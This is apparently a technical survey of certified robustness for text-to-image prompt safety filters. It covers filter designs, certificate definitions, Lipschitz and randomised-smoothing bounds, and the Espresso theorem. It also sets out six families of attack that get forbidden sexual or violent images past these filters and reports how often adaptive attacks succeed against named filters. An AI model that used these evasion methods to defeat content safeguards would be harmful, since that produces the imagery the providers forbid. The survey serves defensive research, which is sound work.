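# Certified robustness for prompt safety filters in text-to-image generation: what guarantees exist and what they cover

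## How a prompt filter works and what a certificate promises

A text-to-image system, or image generator, turns a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. Most public image generators refuse some requests, such as those for sexual or violent pictures. Many do this partly with a prompt filter, which reads the prompt, or the numbers the system computes from it, and determines whether generation may go ahead. People who want a forbidden picture reword the prompt until the filter lets it through. Developers usually respond by testing the filter against the rewordings they know about and fixing the failures.

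Research on certified robustness seeks mathematical proof that a classifier's decision cannot change while the attacker stays within a stated limit. Most of this work concerns image classifiers. No published work appears to both give such a proof against rewording for an image generator's prompt filter and test it in that setting. The nearest results certify prompt filters for language models, a filter that inspects images, a filter for text-image pairs, and the rate at which an image generator still produces content that its developers tried to remove.

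### From prompt to picture

Most research in this area uses Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. Suppose a user types "a red fox in the snow". A tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, marks the start and the end, and pads the sequence to a fixed length. A text encoder then turns the tokens into an embedding, here one vector for each position. In the early versions, the text encoder is CLIP, a network trained on captioned images to map a caption and its image to nearby vectors.

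The picture begins as random noise in a compressed representation called the latent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, set out what follows. At each step t the denoising network predicts the noise in the current latent z twice, once with the prompt's embedding c and once with an empty prompt ∅, and then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

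ε̃ = ε(z, ∅, t) + α · [ε(z, c, t) − ε(z, ∅, t)], with α > 1

The system uses this combined prediction to remove some noise and repeats the step until a clean latent remains, which a decoder converts into pixels. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives 7.5 as a typical α. The prompt's words affect the picture only through the embedding c, so two prompts with almost the same embedding affect the generator in almost the same way, however different they look to a reader.

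Newer generators keep this outline but use different text encoders. *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a move from CLIP to the T5 family of language models and then to large language models, with some generators joining the outputs of several encoders. A filter that works on one encoder's vectors therefore needs retraining for another, and a proof about distances between the first encoder's vectors does not apply to the second's.

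### Where the filter sits and how it decides

A filter can check the prompt's words, its embedding or the finished image. Checking the finished image provides direct evidence of what was generated, but the operator has to run the whole generation first. *InGuard* (Alibaba AAIG team, 2026) adds a detector that inspects a rough estimate of the image partway through denoising. Deployed systems often combine checks at several stages. OpenAI's safety documentation for ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes an early stage that refuses some requests, followed by a monitoring model that checks the generator's text and image inputs and its output image.

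The oldest kind of text filter is a word list, which blocks any prompt that contains a listed word. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) reports that Midjourney, a commercial image service, uses one. A text classifier is a trained model that scores the prompt for forbidden content and blocks it when the score passes a threshold. Its encoder is usually separate from the generator's.

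Other filters classify the embedding that the generator will use. The filter of Qi and colleagues feeds the vector at the end marker into a small three-layer network. *InGuard* averages the vectors of all tokens and grades the result separately for pornography, gore and protected characters. Averaging or summarising can blur the difference between harmless and forbidden prompts. In *AEIOU*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) plotted summary vectors for both kinds and found considerable overlap. Their filter instead examines the separate attention heads inside the encoder and measures how far each head's output points in a direction typical of forbidden prompts. The filter of Liu and colleagues works more like a word list. It maps the prompt and each banned concept into a learned space, and allows the prompt only if its cosine distance from every concept is at least a threshold γ. An operator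 can add a concept without retraining.

*GuardT2I*, by Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024), uses a language model to translate the prompt's embedding back into plain words. It then searches the translation for listed words and compares it with the original prompt, flagging a poor match. The translation of a harmless prompt should be close to what the user wrote, but apparent nonsense that encodes a nude figure should translate into a description of one. This design complicates a proof, which has to cover the translation as well as the two checks.

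### When the filter and the generator read different things

CLIP accepts 77 tokens, and Stable Diffusion cuts anything longer (Kim and No, 2026, *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*). If a filter reads the full text and the forbidden phrase starts at token 90, the filter blocks a prompt whose picture would have been harmless. The danger arises when the filter reads less of the prompt than the generator does. *PathLDM* (2023), which generates microscope images of tissue, handles up to 154 tokens by encoding two halves separately and joining the results. A filter that still cut prompts at 77 tokens would miss the second half of a long prompt.

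A filter that shares Stable Diffusion's text encoder can still miss information that shapes the picture. CLIP's training optimises only the vector at the end marker, but Stable Diffusion conditions the picture on the vectors at all 77 positions, so a filter on the end marker uses one vector out of 77. How much it misses is hard to tell. Kim and No studied 458 prompts for which Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces a training image. When they set the vectors of the prompt's own words to zero, the pictures stayed fairly close to the originals, with an average similarity score of 0.42. When they kept only the word vectors and zeroed the end marker and the padding, the score fell to 0.04. The padding vectors in that version are near-copies of the end-marker vector, so a filter that reads the end marker may miss less than the one-in-77 figure suggests. But these prompts are unusual, and Stable Diffusion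 2.1 pads differently.

Some systems also rewrite the prompt before generating an image. Zeng and colleagues found that models trained on long captions do worse on short prompts, and that rewriting the prompt reduces the problem. A filter that runs before the rewriting checks text that the generator never receives. Anyone stating a guarantee therefore has to specify whether it covers the typed prompt, the rewritten prompt, the tokens left after truncation, or a particular vector.

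### The definition of a certificate

Call that object x, and let f(x) be the filter's decision, "block" or "allow". A certificate at x is a proof that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ r.

The distance D determines which kinds of change count and how to measure them. It might be the number of words an attacker replaces, the number of tokens added, or the straight-line distance between two embeddings. The radius r sets how much change the proof covers. Together, D and r form the part of the threat model (the statement of what an attacker may do) that the proof can use. A radius is meaningful only with its D, since a radius of 2 could mean two replaced words or two units of embedding distance, which are different claims about different attackers. The certified radius at x is the largest r for which the proof succeeds. It may be smaller than the distance at which the decision actually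 changes, because a conservative method can fail to prove a guarantee that holds.

For example, a toy filter blocks any prompt that contains at least two of four listed words (blood, gore, corpse, wound) and allows all other prompts. Let D be the number of words that an attacker replaces, each with a single word.

| Prompt | Listed words | Decision | Correct? | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
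| a corpse with a wound covered in blood | 3 | block | yes | 1 |
| a dead man with his throat cut open | 0 | allow | no | 1 |
| blood oranges in a white bowl | 1 | allow | yes | 0 |

In the first row, replacing one word removes at most one listed word, so at least two remain and the filter still blocks the prompt. This proof covers every possible replacement, including words nobody has thought of.

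The certificate does not cover two replacements. "A body with a gash covered in blood" contains one listed word, so the filter allows it, though the picture would be much the same. The certificate also does not cover an attacker who keeps the original words but types them as "cor pse" and "wo und", because the added spaces change the number of words and D measures only one-for-one replacement.

The second row has the same certified radius as the first, but the filter's decision there is wrong. The proof is still valid because one replacement can add at most one listed word, so the filter would still allow the prompt. The certificate establishes that the mistake is stable. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) make this point about certified robustness in general in *Position*. A certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input that gets a different decision, whether or not the current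 decision is correct. Their extreme example is a classifier that returns the same answer everywhere, which is certified at every input but useless. A prompt filter that allowed everything would likewise have an unlimited certified radius.

This matters most for user prompts, because such a prompt may already be an attacker's reworded version, and a certificate computed at that prompt cannot show whether it is. The useful guarantee is computed at a forbidden prompt that the filter correctly blocks, and it covers a user's prompt only if that prompt lies within r of the blocked one.

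### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy measures correctness as well as robustness. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define it at radius r as the share of a test set that the classifier gets right with a decision certified at that radius. In the toy example, the filter is right on two of the three prompts. Two prompts have a certificate at radius 1, but the filter is wrong on one of them, so its certified accuracy at that radius is one in three. At radius 2, its certified accuracy is zero.

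Certified accuracy is measured on labelled test data, so it describes the filter's record on that test set and does not guarantee the result for any particular new prompt. It also falls as r grows. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a classifier from Cohen and colleagues was right on 67% of test images and certifiably right on 49% at a radius of 0.5, measured as straight-line distance between images. With settings chosen for a radius of 3.0, certified accuracy was 12% and ordinary accuracy dropped to 44%. If most of a prompt filter's test prompts are harmless, its certified accuracy can be high even if it does poorly on the forbidden prompts that attackers start from.

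### Exact proofs and proofs with a confidence level

The conclusion of the counting argument for the toy filter always holds if its assumptions do. A filter with a flat boundary in embedding space, which blocks a prompt with embedding x when w·x + b > 0, is nearly as easy to certify. The distance from x to the boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, and no smaller change to the embedding can alter the decision.

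Neural networks are harder to certify. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), notes that deciding exactly whether an attack exists is NP-complete for a neural network, which makes it impractical for large models. Many methods therefore compute a cautious lower bound on robustness. When such a method declines to certify a prompt, an attack may exist, or the bound may be too loose.

Randomised smoothing instead classifies many randomly corrupted copies of an input and derives a certificate from the share of votes for the winning decision. Because that share is estimated from a finite sample, the certified radius can be too large. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and limited the chance of this error to 0.1%. Certifying each ImageNet image took 110 seconds.

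"Certified with 99% confidence" means that the certifying procedure has at most a 1% chance of issuing a false certificate each time it runs. It does not mean that 1% of attacks succeed. Over 10,000 prompts, the procedure could issue as many as 100 false certificates on average, and the operator would not know which ones they were.

### Why testing cannot replace a proof

Testing a filter against known attacks usually measures the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that get forbidden content through. A single success proves that the filter can fail, but a new method might succeed even after a thousand attempts have failed. Cohen and colleagues point to a series of defences that looked sound until someone built a stronger attack.

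An operator can try every variant of a prompt only for the smallest changes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a ten-token prompt has about half a million variants that differ in one token, few enough to run through the filter one by one, but more than a hundred billion that differ in two.

As Li and colleagues observe, attacks and proofs are most informative together because they approach the true limit from opposite sides. In the first row of the toy table, the proof shows that one replacement is never enough, and the "body with a gash" prompt shows that two can be, so the filter's true radius is 1. For real filters, a wide gap usually remains between the largest change proved harmless and the smallest change found to work.

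Researchers disagree about what the proofs are worth in practice. Cullen and colleagues argue that today's certificates may provide more of an appearance of security than actual security, and that an attacker who can see them learns where not to search. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certification as a way out of the cycle of attack and repair, and treats resistance to small bounded changes as a minimum requirement for safety-critical uses. The two positions are compatible. A valid exact certificate does end the cycle for attacks within D and r, because no future attack of that kind can succeed. How much this is worth for a prompt filter depends on how many real attackers stay within those limits.

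## What the filter must withstand

### The property a provider wants

A provider that forbids certain pictures wants its filter to block every prompt that would produce one, however the user words it, and to let all other prompts through.

Stating the wish precisely takes the generator as well as the filter. Write G(p, s) for the picture that the generator makes from prompt p and starting noise s. Let J be the provider's rule for judging pictures, with J = 1 for a forbidden one. The prompts that the filter has to block form the set

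H = { p : J(G(p, s)) = 1 with probability at least τ over the choice of s }

and the provider wants f(p) = "block" for every p in H.

The threshold τ exists because the same prompt can produce a forbidden picture with one noise sample and a harmless picture with another. The benchmark Six-CD, as *InGuard* describes it, accounts for this by keeping a risky prompt only if at least four of five runs produce an unsafe picture. *InGuard*'s own evaluation generates one picture per prompt and generator, always with the same random seed.

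The rule J is a policy choice. In the *InGuard* evaluation, any visible blood counts as gore, blurred or ambiguous pictures count as harmless, and the protected characters include SpongeBob but not Batman. Another provider would choose a different rule and get a different H from the same generator.

H also changes when the provider replaces the generator. *InGuard* tested the same 2,400 sexual prompts on five open generators. HunyuanImage-2.1 produced a pornographic picture for 77% of them and FLUX.2-klein for 31%. Older attack prompts also become less effective on newer generators. Strings that the attack method MMA-Diffusion had tuned against early versions of Stable Diffusion produced pornographic pictures only 1% to 26% of the time on the five newer generators.

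A prompt's wording is a poor guide to whether it belongs to H. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Inel and colleagues, 2024) set up a public challenge to collect prompts that trigger unsafe images for non-obvious reasons. Harmless prompts can also sound unsafe. Qi and colleagues' harmless prompts include one about bridesmaid dresses in "nude" tones and one about a medical exercise on gunshot wounds.

A prompt filter's false alarm rate can depend heavily on whether a prompt is judged by its wording or by the picture it produces. The *InGuard* prompt classifier flags 4% to 7% of prompts with harmless wording, depending on the generator, but 35% to 47% of prompts whose picture came out safe. That second rate would be lower on ordinary traffic, because the test set contains many risky prompts. A provider may well want to block many of those prompts anyway, since the same prompt could have produced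 a forbidden picture from a different sample of noise. Anyone who quotes a false alarm rate has to say which standard was used.

### Why a certificate does not yet express it

A certificate covers a different set, the prompts within distance r of one prompt x. This set fits H badly in both directions.

The neighborhood of a forbidden prompt can contain harmless prompts. Wang and colleagues give two beach-scene prompts that differ by one adjective. Only one produces nudity, but their summary vectors are close together. If a certificate at the forbidden prompt covered one added or deleted word, the filter would have to block the harmless prompt too. A filter that handles such pairs correctly can therefore have only a small certified radius at the forbidden prompt, regardless of the proof technique.

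H also contains prompts that are far from every prompt on the provider's list. A user can describe the same scene as a listed prompt without reusing any of its words, so the two prompts are far apart when distance is measured by the number of words changed.

Certificates would establish the property only if someone proved that every member of H lies within the certified distance of a prompt that the filter correctly blocks. No such proof exists, and it is hard to see how one could be constructed, because it would have to cover the text encoder, every denoising step that leads to the picture, and J, which is either human judgement or another trained model. An operator can cover more of H by certifying more forbidden prompts, but cannot show that all of H is covered.

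### What attackers know and how often they can try

Researchers usually distinguish black-box attackers, who can only submit prompts and see the output, from white-box attackers, who know the system's internals. Wang and colleagues use an intermediate case that suits open generators well. Their white-box attacker can get images only by querying the service, but has an identical copy of the text encoder and knows how the filter works. Qi and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, who has the generator's parameters and full knowledge of the defences.

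Test results depend heavily on whether the attacks are black-box or white-box, because a filter that stops every black-box attack may let through a quarter of the white-box ones. An exact certificate holds within its radius regardless of how much the attacker knows or how many times they try.

Measured success rates are more sensitive to the number of tries. A filter without randomness always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so a blocked attacker has to vary the wording. Suppose each new variant had a 1.84% chance of getting past the filter and producing a forbidden picture, independently of the others. The attacker would then have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty variants. This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and a provider can suspend an account after repeated refusals. But a rate per prompt will usually understate a persistent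 attacker's chance of success. Once the filter allows a prompt, the attacker can also rerun it with fresh noise until a forbidden picture appears, which is a reason to set τ low.

### How current filters fare

None of the three filters below has a certificate. Two of them, SafeGuider (the end-marker classifier of Qi and colleagues) and AEIOU (the attention-head method of Wang and colleagues), have published results under attack.

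Qi and colleagues divide attacks into two families. Vocabulary substitution replaces explicit terms with euphemisms or indirect descriptions that still read naturally. Symbol injection uses tokens that look innocuous or meaningless but whose embedding resembles that of a forbidden request. Qi's team collected 19,860 prompts, about half of them harmless captions and the rest attacks from both families, and trained on roughly 80% of them. Wang and colleagues trained on 2,000 prompts and tested on more than 33,000 others, and their filter caught 98.3% of the forbidden prompts. A version trained without attack prompts did equally well overall, which is encouraging for catching new attacks.

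The table shows the share of forbidden prompts that each filter let through. The AEIOU figures are for the version trained without attack prompts. SafeGuider's training data included other MMA-Diffusion strings but nothing from the other four sources. The two teams did not use identical prompts from each source, so small differences between the columns mean little.

| Source of the prompts | How they arose | SafeGuider missed | AEIOU missed |
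|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | real users' prompts | 5.5% (sexual), 1.4% (other) | 3.2% (milder), 1.1% (more harmful) |
| SneakyPrompt | search for replacement words | 2.8% | 1.9% |
| MMA-Diffusion | search guided by the text encoder | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Ring-A-Bell | search for strings that carry a concept | 0.01% | 0% |
| P4D | inserted tokens tuned by search | 0.5% | 0.6% |

Both filters do worst on attack prompts that people wrote in ordinary language. Strange-looking strings are easier to catch, and Qi and colleagues suggest this is because they lie much further from harmless captions in the encoder's space than the naturally worded attacks do.

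When SafeGuider flags a prompt, it normally searches for words to drop until the embedding scores as safe, then generates an image from the rest instead of refusing. This removed 82% to 93% of the explicit content, depending on the test set, as measured by a nudity detector. The misses in the table are therefore misses by the classifier, and an operator who wants to block forbidden prompts would have to use the classifier alone and refuse what it flags.

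#### False alarms

The low false alarm rates reported for SafeGuider and AEIOU come from easy tests. SafeGuider flagged 0.70% of harmless prompts from one caption collection and 0.15% from another, and AEIOU flagged 0.9%. Captions of everyday photographs rarely come close to prohibited content, and Wang and colleagues had also removed every caption that contained a sensitive word. The 4% to 7% in the *InGuard* evaluation comes from a test set that deliberately includes harmless prompts that are close to prohibited ones, such as prompts for characters that merely resemble a protected one. That range is probably nearer to what a provider would see on difficult prompts.

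Both teams also tested GuardT2I, the filter that translates embeddings back into words, and got very different results. Wang and colleagues report that it rejected 7.8% of harmless captions, while Qi and colleagues report 48% for captions from the same collection and 73% for captions from another. A likely cause is the threshold. GuardT2I also missed fewer of the I2P prompts in Qi and colleagues' tests (25% to 34%, against 38% to 41% in Wang and colleagues'), as would happen with a stricter threshold. A detection rate or false alarm rate is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold and the harmless test prompts.

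#### Attackers who know the filter

Qi and colleagues tested SafeGuider with attacks based on the P4D prompts, using Stable Diffusion 1.4. They counted an attack as successful only if the prompt got past the filter and the image contained nudity. Without adaptation, 0.46% of attacks succeeded, and inserting up to nine extra end markers at various places in the prompt made no difference. They then ran a search that rewarded both evasion and harmful content. The best balance between the two raised the success rate to 1.84%. When the search rewarded only evasion, 7.3% of prompts got past the filter, but only 13% of those still produced nudity.

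The percentages match a test set of 218 prompts, where 0.46% is one prompt and 1.84% is four. That is a small sample to support a claim of robustness, and it covers one prompt set, one generator and one kind of forbidden content. Overwriting the end-marker vector directly got past the filter, though according to the paper, no typed prompt corresponds to the result.

Wang and colleagues attacked AEIOU with 100 explicit target prompts, also on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their black-box attack, SneakyPrompt, succeeded 46 to 48 times when the only defence was a check for sensitive words, and never against AEIOU. Zero successes in 100 attempts is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 3%. Their white-box attack, a version of MMA-Diffusion adapted to the filter, succeeded in 28 cases as judged by three human raters, or 31 as judged by an image classifier. It needed nearly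 50 GB of graphics memory instead of under 10, which is more than most home computers have but is available on rented ones.

Adding 25 of the successful prompts to the training data, with a heavy weight, then cut the success rate of the same kind of attack to 6% or 7%. This is a large improvement against that search method, but the experiment gives no information about how the filter would perform against a different one. Certification is supposed to end this cycle of attack and repair.

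The 1.84% and 28% figures do not establish that SafeGuider is the stronger filter, because the two teams started from different prompts and balanced evasion against harm differently in their searches. Each team also designed the attack on its own defence, and a motivated outsider might do better against either.

#### A filter that nobody has attacked

The *InGuard* evaluation of September 2026 is the most recent of the three and uses the newest generators. Its prompt classifier flagged 95% to 99% of the requests that produced a forbidden picture, depending on the generator. It did worst on gore, flagging 89% of such requests on two of the five generators.

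The system refuses only the most serious of these prompts. For the others, it alters the embedding to steer the picture away from the forbidden content, which made 30% to 68% of the unsafe pictures safe. A detector that runs partway through generation is meant to stop the rest. With all three stages working, 97.9% to 98.8% of requests ended in a safe picture or a refusal. About half of the requests would have produced a safe picture without protection, so the failure rate is more informative when measured on the other half, where roughly 2% to 4% still produced a forbidden picture. The system also blocked or visibly altered 2.6% to 4.5% of harmless requests.

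These results hold for prompts that an AI model wrote as descriptions of real images, with some rewritten to include cartoon characters. Nobody in the evaluation tried to get past the filter, and the team leaves robustness against adversarial rewriting for future work. The figures are a fair estimate for users who ask plainly, but they don't support a robustness claim.

*Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* (Kern, 2026) reported in October that researchers had bypassed the nudity safeguards of OpenAI and Google, and that newer models were said to be more susceptible.

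### Six types of attack

A certificate needs a measure of how much the attacker has changed, so this section groups attacks by what the attacker may alter. In each type below, the attacker may know any amount about the filter and have any number of tries. Real attackers also combine types, and a proof against one type does not cover the combination.

1. Character edits. The attacker misspells a word, splits it with a space or swaps a letter for a similar-looking symbol. The natural measure is the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced. One such edit can change several tokens, so a small number of characters is not always a small change for the encoder. None of the three evaluations has a test set for this type.

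2. Added words. The attacker leaves the forbidden request intact and puts other text before, after or inside it. The measure is the number of added tokens. The extra end markers tried on SafeGuider are a narrow case. P4D also inserts tokens, but it chooses them by search and so overlaps with type 5.

3. Substituted words. The attacker replaces some words and keeps the rest, typically trading an explicit term for a milder one. The measure is the number of replaced words. SneakyPrompt belongs here, and both SafeGuider and AEIOU did well against it.

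4. Full rewrites. The attacker describes the same picture afresh, perhaps indirectly, at a different length or in another language. No small count of edits limits this type, and two texts with the same meaning need not share a word. The I2P prompts come closest among the tests, but they are a fixed collection. Neither team tried an attacker who keeps rephrasing in natural language after each refusal, which is probably what most determined users do.

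5. Meaningless strings found by search. A program looks for tokens that make no sense to a reader but steer the generator towards forbidden content. The string may share nothing with the original request, so a word count gives no useful limit here either. This is the type that researchers have tested most thoroughly, and the only one for which both teams report an attack by someone who knew the filter.

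6. Embeddings supplied directly. The attacker skips the text and hands the generator a set of vectors, which need not correspond to any prompt. The measure is the distance between embeddings. A service that accepts only typed prompts does not expose this route, and someone who runs an open generator at home can simply remove the filter.

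## Certificates measured in the encoder's embedding space

Robustness is easiest to prove against an attacker who supplies embeddings directly, because every change to an embedding has a measurable length and the classifier that takes it as input is usually small enough to analyse. Changes to words are harder to handle because they are discrete and pass through a large text encoder before they reach the classifier.

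Below, x is the embedding that the filter reads, δ is the attacker's change to it, and ‖δ‖ is the straight-line length of that change. Knowing the certified radius does not establish whether any reworded prompt falls inside it.

### Distance to a flat boundary

For a linear filter, which blocks a prompt when its score w·x + b is above zero, the certified radius is the distance to the boundary, |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. Adding δ to x changes the score by w·δ, whose size is at most ‖w‖ · ‖δ‖, so no change shorter than the radius can bring the score to zero. The radius is exact because an attacker who moves straight against w reaches the boundary at that distance. For example, if w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 2), the score is 12, ‖w‖ is 5, and the certified radius is 2.4.

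Many classifiers pass the score through a sigmoid, a curve that turns any number into a confidence between 0 and 1, and block when the confidence exceeds a threshold t. Because the sigmoid always rises, this is the same as blocking when the score exceeds ln(t/(1 − t)), so the boundary shifts but stays flat. With t = 0.2, it shifts to a score of −1.39, and the radius in the example grows to about 2.7. The boundary also moves the same distance toward harmless prompts, and some of them end up blocked.

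The drawback of a linear filter is that it can be inaccurate. If forbidden and harmless prompts overlap in the embedding space, as Wang and colleagues found for summary vectors, no flat boundary separates them well.

### Bounding the slope of a neural network

The classifiers in SafeGuider and *InGuard* are small neural networks with curved boundaries, and the distance to a curved boundary is hard to compute. A Lipschitz constant gives a cautious substitute. A score g has Lipschitz constant L if

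|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for every x and x′.

If the filter's score g has Lipschitz constant L and the filter blocks an embedding x because g(x) > t, it also blocks every embedding closer to x than (g(x) − t)/L. That distance is therefore a certified radius.

Some networks have separate outputs for "block" and "allow" and choose the larger. If the whole network has Lipschitz constant L and the larger output leads by a margin M, the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) gives the radius as M/(L√2). The √2 accounts for an attacker who lowers one output while raising the other. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) gives a version for other measures of distance and sets the radius to zero wherever the original decision is wrong. Under the convention used so far here, a wrong decision can have a large radius, so comparing published radii requires knowing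 which convention each one uses.

An operator can bound L by multiplying the layers' constants. A layer's constant is the most that its weight matrix can stretch any vector, and the common activation functions add no stretching. Suppose a three-layer network has a constant of 3 at each layer and a margin of 10 at some prompt. Then L is at most 27 and the radius is 10/(27 × 1.41), or about 0.26. The true distance is probably larger, since L reaches 27 only if all three layers stretch the same direction as much as they can. Cohen and colleagues noted in 2019 that such bounds tend to be very loose on expressive networks.

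A large margin alone is not evidence of robustness. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten multiplies both the margin and the Lipschitz constant L by ten and leaves the boundary where it was. The training loss that Qi and colleagues give for SafeGuider averages the errors on safe and unsafe prompts and has no term that limits L. SafeGuider's safety scores therefore give little indication of how far a prompt lies from the boundary.

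The usual remedy is to build every layer so that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1, then train the network for large margins. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, a constrained network trained without regard to margins produces correct certificates with radii close to zero. Network size is less of an obstacle than it was. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained image classifiers of this kind with one to two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% at a radius of 1. A prompt filter's classifier needs only a few layers, but the text encoder in front of it is harder to constrain because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant over unbounded inputs.

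### Voting over noisy embeddings

Gaussian smoothing, a form of randomised smoothing, needs no knowledge of the network's slope. The operator corrupts each copy of the embedding by adding noise of standard deviation σ to every number in it. Let p be the share of copies that the ordinary classifier, called the base filter, flags. The smoothed filter blocks the prompt if p exceeds a threshold t, and its certified radius is

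r = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(t)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and t = 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × (1.28 − 0), or about 0.64.

The proof by Cohen and colleagues imagines the worst base filter that is consistent with the observed share. Moving x by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. Of all base filters that flag a share p of the original cloud, the one whose share drops most has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. For that filter the share drops to

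Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

and requiring this to stay above t gives the radius. If the base filter really is linear and t is 0.5, the formula returns the exact distance to the boundary. In general, Φ⁻¹(p) is a function of x with Lipschitz constant 1/σ, so smoothing takes a filter whose slope is unknown and produces one whose slope is bounded.

In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the adjustable-threshold version to certify "unsafe" decisions by a filter that reads a text and an image together. They add the Gaussian noise to the image and treat the text separately. They set t far below one half, which enlarges the radius for flagged inputs. In the example above, lowering t from 0.5 to 0.1 doubles the radius to 1.28. However, the filter then also blocks every harmless prompt for which the base filter flags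 more than a tenth of the noisy copies.

The operator has to estimate p from a sample, which limits the radius even when every copy is flagged. If all n copies are flagged, p is at least 0.001^(1/n) with 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.5 and t = 0.5, this caps the radius at 1.23 for 1,000 copies and 1.91 for 100,000. For vision-language models, which read an image and a text and reply in text, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* that a hundredth or even a thousandth of the usual sample is enough, with little loss. Computation should matter less for a prompt filter anyway, because the text encoder runs once per prompt and only the small classifier has to process the noisy copies.

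The guarantee applies to the smoothed filter, so the operator has to deploy the vote and not just the base filter. The deployed filter can use fewer copies than were used for certification, but a small sample leaves some votes too close to decide. In one ImageNet test by Cohen and colleagues, the classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can search for near ties, so a prompt filter should block any prompt on which it abstains.

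The base filter also has to classify noisy embeddings well, so it usually has to be trained on them. For an embedding of 768 numbers, noise with σ = 0.5 typically has a length of about 14, far more than the 0.64 that the certificate covers.

### Espresso: a certificate for generated images

*Espresso* (Das, Duddu and colleagues, 2024) presents what it describes as the first certificate for a method of keeping unwanted concepts out of an image generator's output. Espresso filters finished images, not prompts, but it is the closest worked example to a certified prompt filter because it decides by comparing embeddings, as several prompt filters do.

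CLIP converts the generated image into an embedding x and two short phrases into text embeddings, u for the unacceptable concept and a for an acceptable counterpart. The pairs include "nudity" and "clean", "violence" and "peaceful", and "R2D2" and "robot". Espresso flags the image if x is sufficiently closer to u than to a. Stable Diffusion's built-in image filter appears to measure only the similarity to unacceptable concepts, so an attacker can move the embedding in any direction that lowers that similarity. Two reference points also let Das and colleagues fine-tune CLIP to push the acceptable and unacceptable text embeddings apart.

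The filter's confidence that the image is unacceptable is

g(x) = exp(κ cos(x, u)) / [exp(κ cos(x, u)) + exp(κ cos(x, a))],

where κ is a scale factor of 100, and it flags the image when g(x) > t. Anyone checking the theorem against the paper should note that it uses τ for this scale factor, although an earlier equation defines τ as 1/100.

**Theorem.** If g(x) > t, the filter also flags x + δ for every δ with

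‖δ‖ ≤ (1 − κ / (κ + 2|g(x) − t|)) · ‖x‖.

The proof is a Lipschitz argument in which the constant depends on the length of the embedding.

1. Call the two scaled similarities s_u = κ cos(x, u) and s_a = κ cos(x, a). When s_u changes, g changes at a rate of g(1 − g), which is never more than 1/4. The same limit holds for s_a, with the opposite sign.
2. Moving x changes its cosine with a fixed vector at a rate of at most 1/‖x‖. The rate is highest when the two are perpendicular and zero when they are parallel. Each scaled similarity therefore changes at a rate of at most κ/‖x‖.
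3. By the chain rule, g changes at a rate of at most (1/4)(κ/‖x‖) + (1/4)(κ/‖x‖) = κ/(2‖x‖).
4. This limit gets weaker as the embedding gets shorter. A change of length ‖δ‖ can shorten x to ‖x‖ − ‖δ‖ at most, so along the whole path g changes by no more than κ‖δ‖ / (2(‖x‖ − ‖δ‖)).
5. The filter keeps flagging the image as long as this change is no larger than the gap |g(x) − t|. Solving for ‖δ‖ gives the theorem.

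Das and colleagues then computed the radius for test images of eleven concepts. Certified accuracy on the unacceptable images fell by less than 5% up to a radius of 0.07 and stayed above 50% for every concept up to 0.15. Certified radii were below 0.15 across the concepts, and the image embeddings had an average length of 17, so the guarantee covers changes of less than 1% of that length. The embeddings of acceptable and unacceptable images were at least 7 apart. Das and colleagues call the bound loose and leave a tighter one to future work.

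The paper defends the bound's usefulness by citing a search in which changes of only 0.028 produced embeddings that might evade the filter. That search used a version without the fine-tuning. The search shows that some images lie very near the boundary, but this gives the certificate limited support, because any image that a change of 0.028 can push over the boundary must have a certified radius below 0.028.

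In empirical tests, Espresso missed 14% of the images from real users' sexual prompts and wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary ones. The word-replacement attack SneakyPrompt got 40% of its nude images past Espresso, compared with 67% past the strongest earlier image filter. A certified radius of 0.15 around each correctly flagged image is unlikely to help here, because a new prompt produces a new image.

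### Why Espresso's radii are so small

Most of the smallness comes from the formula. With t = 0.5, the gap |g(x) − t| can never exceed 0.5, because g is a confidence and cannot exceed 1. Putting in κ = 100 and ‖x‖ = 17, the largest radius that the theorem can give for any image is

(1 − 100/101) × 17 ≈ 0.17.

An image that the filter flags with near certainty gets a radius of 0.17, however far it is from the boundary.

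At t = 0.5 there is a better way to certify the same filter. The filter flags an image exactly when cos(x, u) > cos(x, a). If u and a are scaled to length 1, this is the same as x·(u − a) > 0, which is a linear filter with w = u − a and b = 0. The distance formula for a flat boundary then gives the exact radius:

r = ‖x‖ · (cos(x, u) − cos(x, a)) / √(2 − 2 cos(u, a)).

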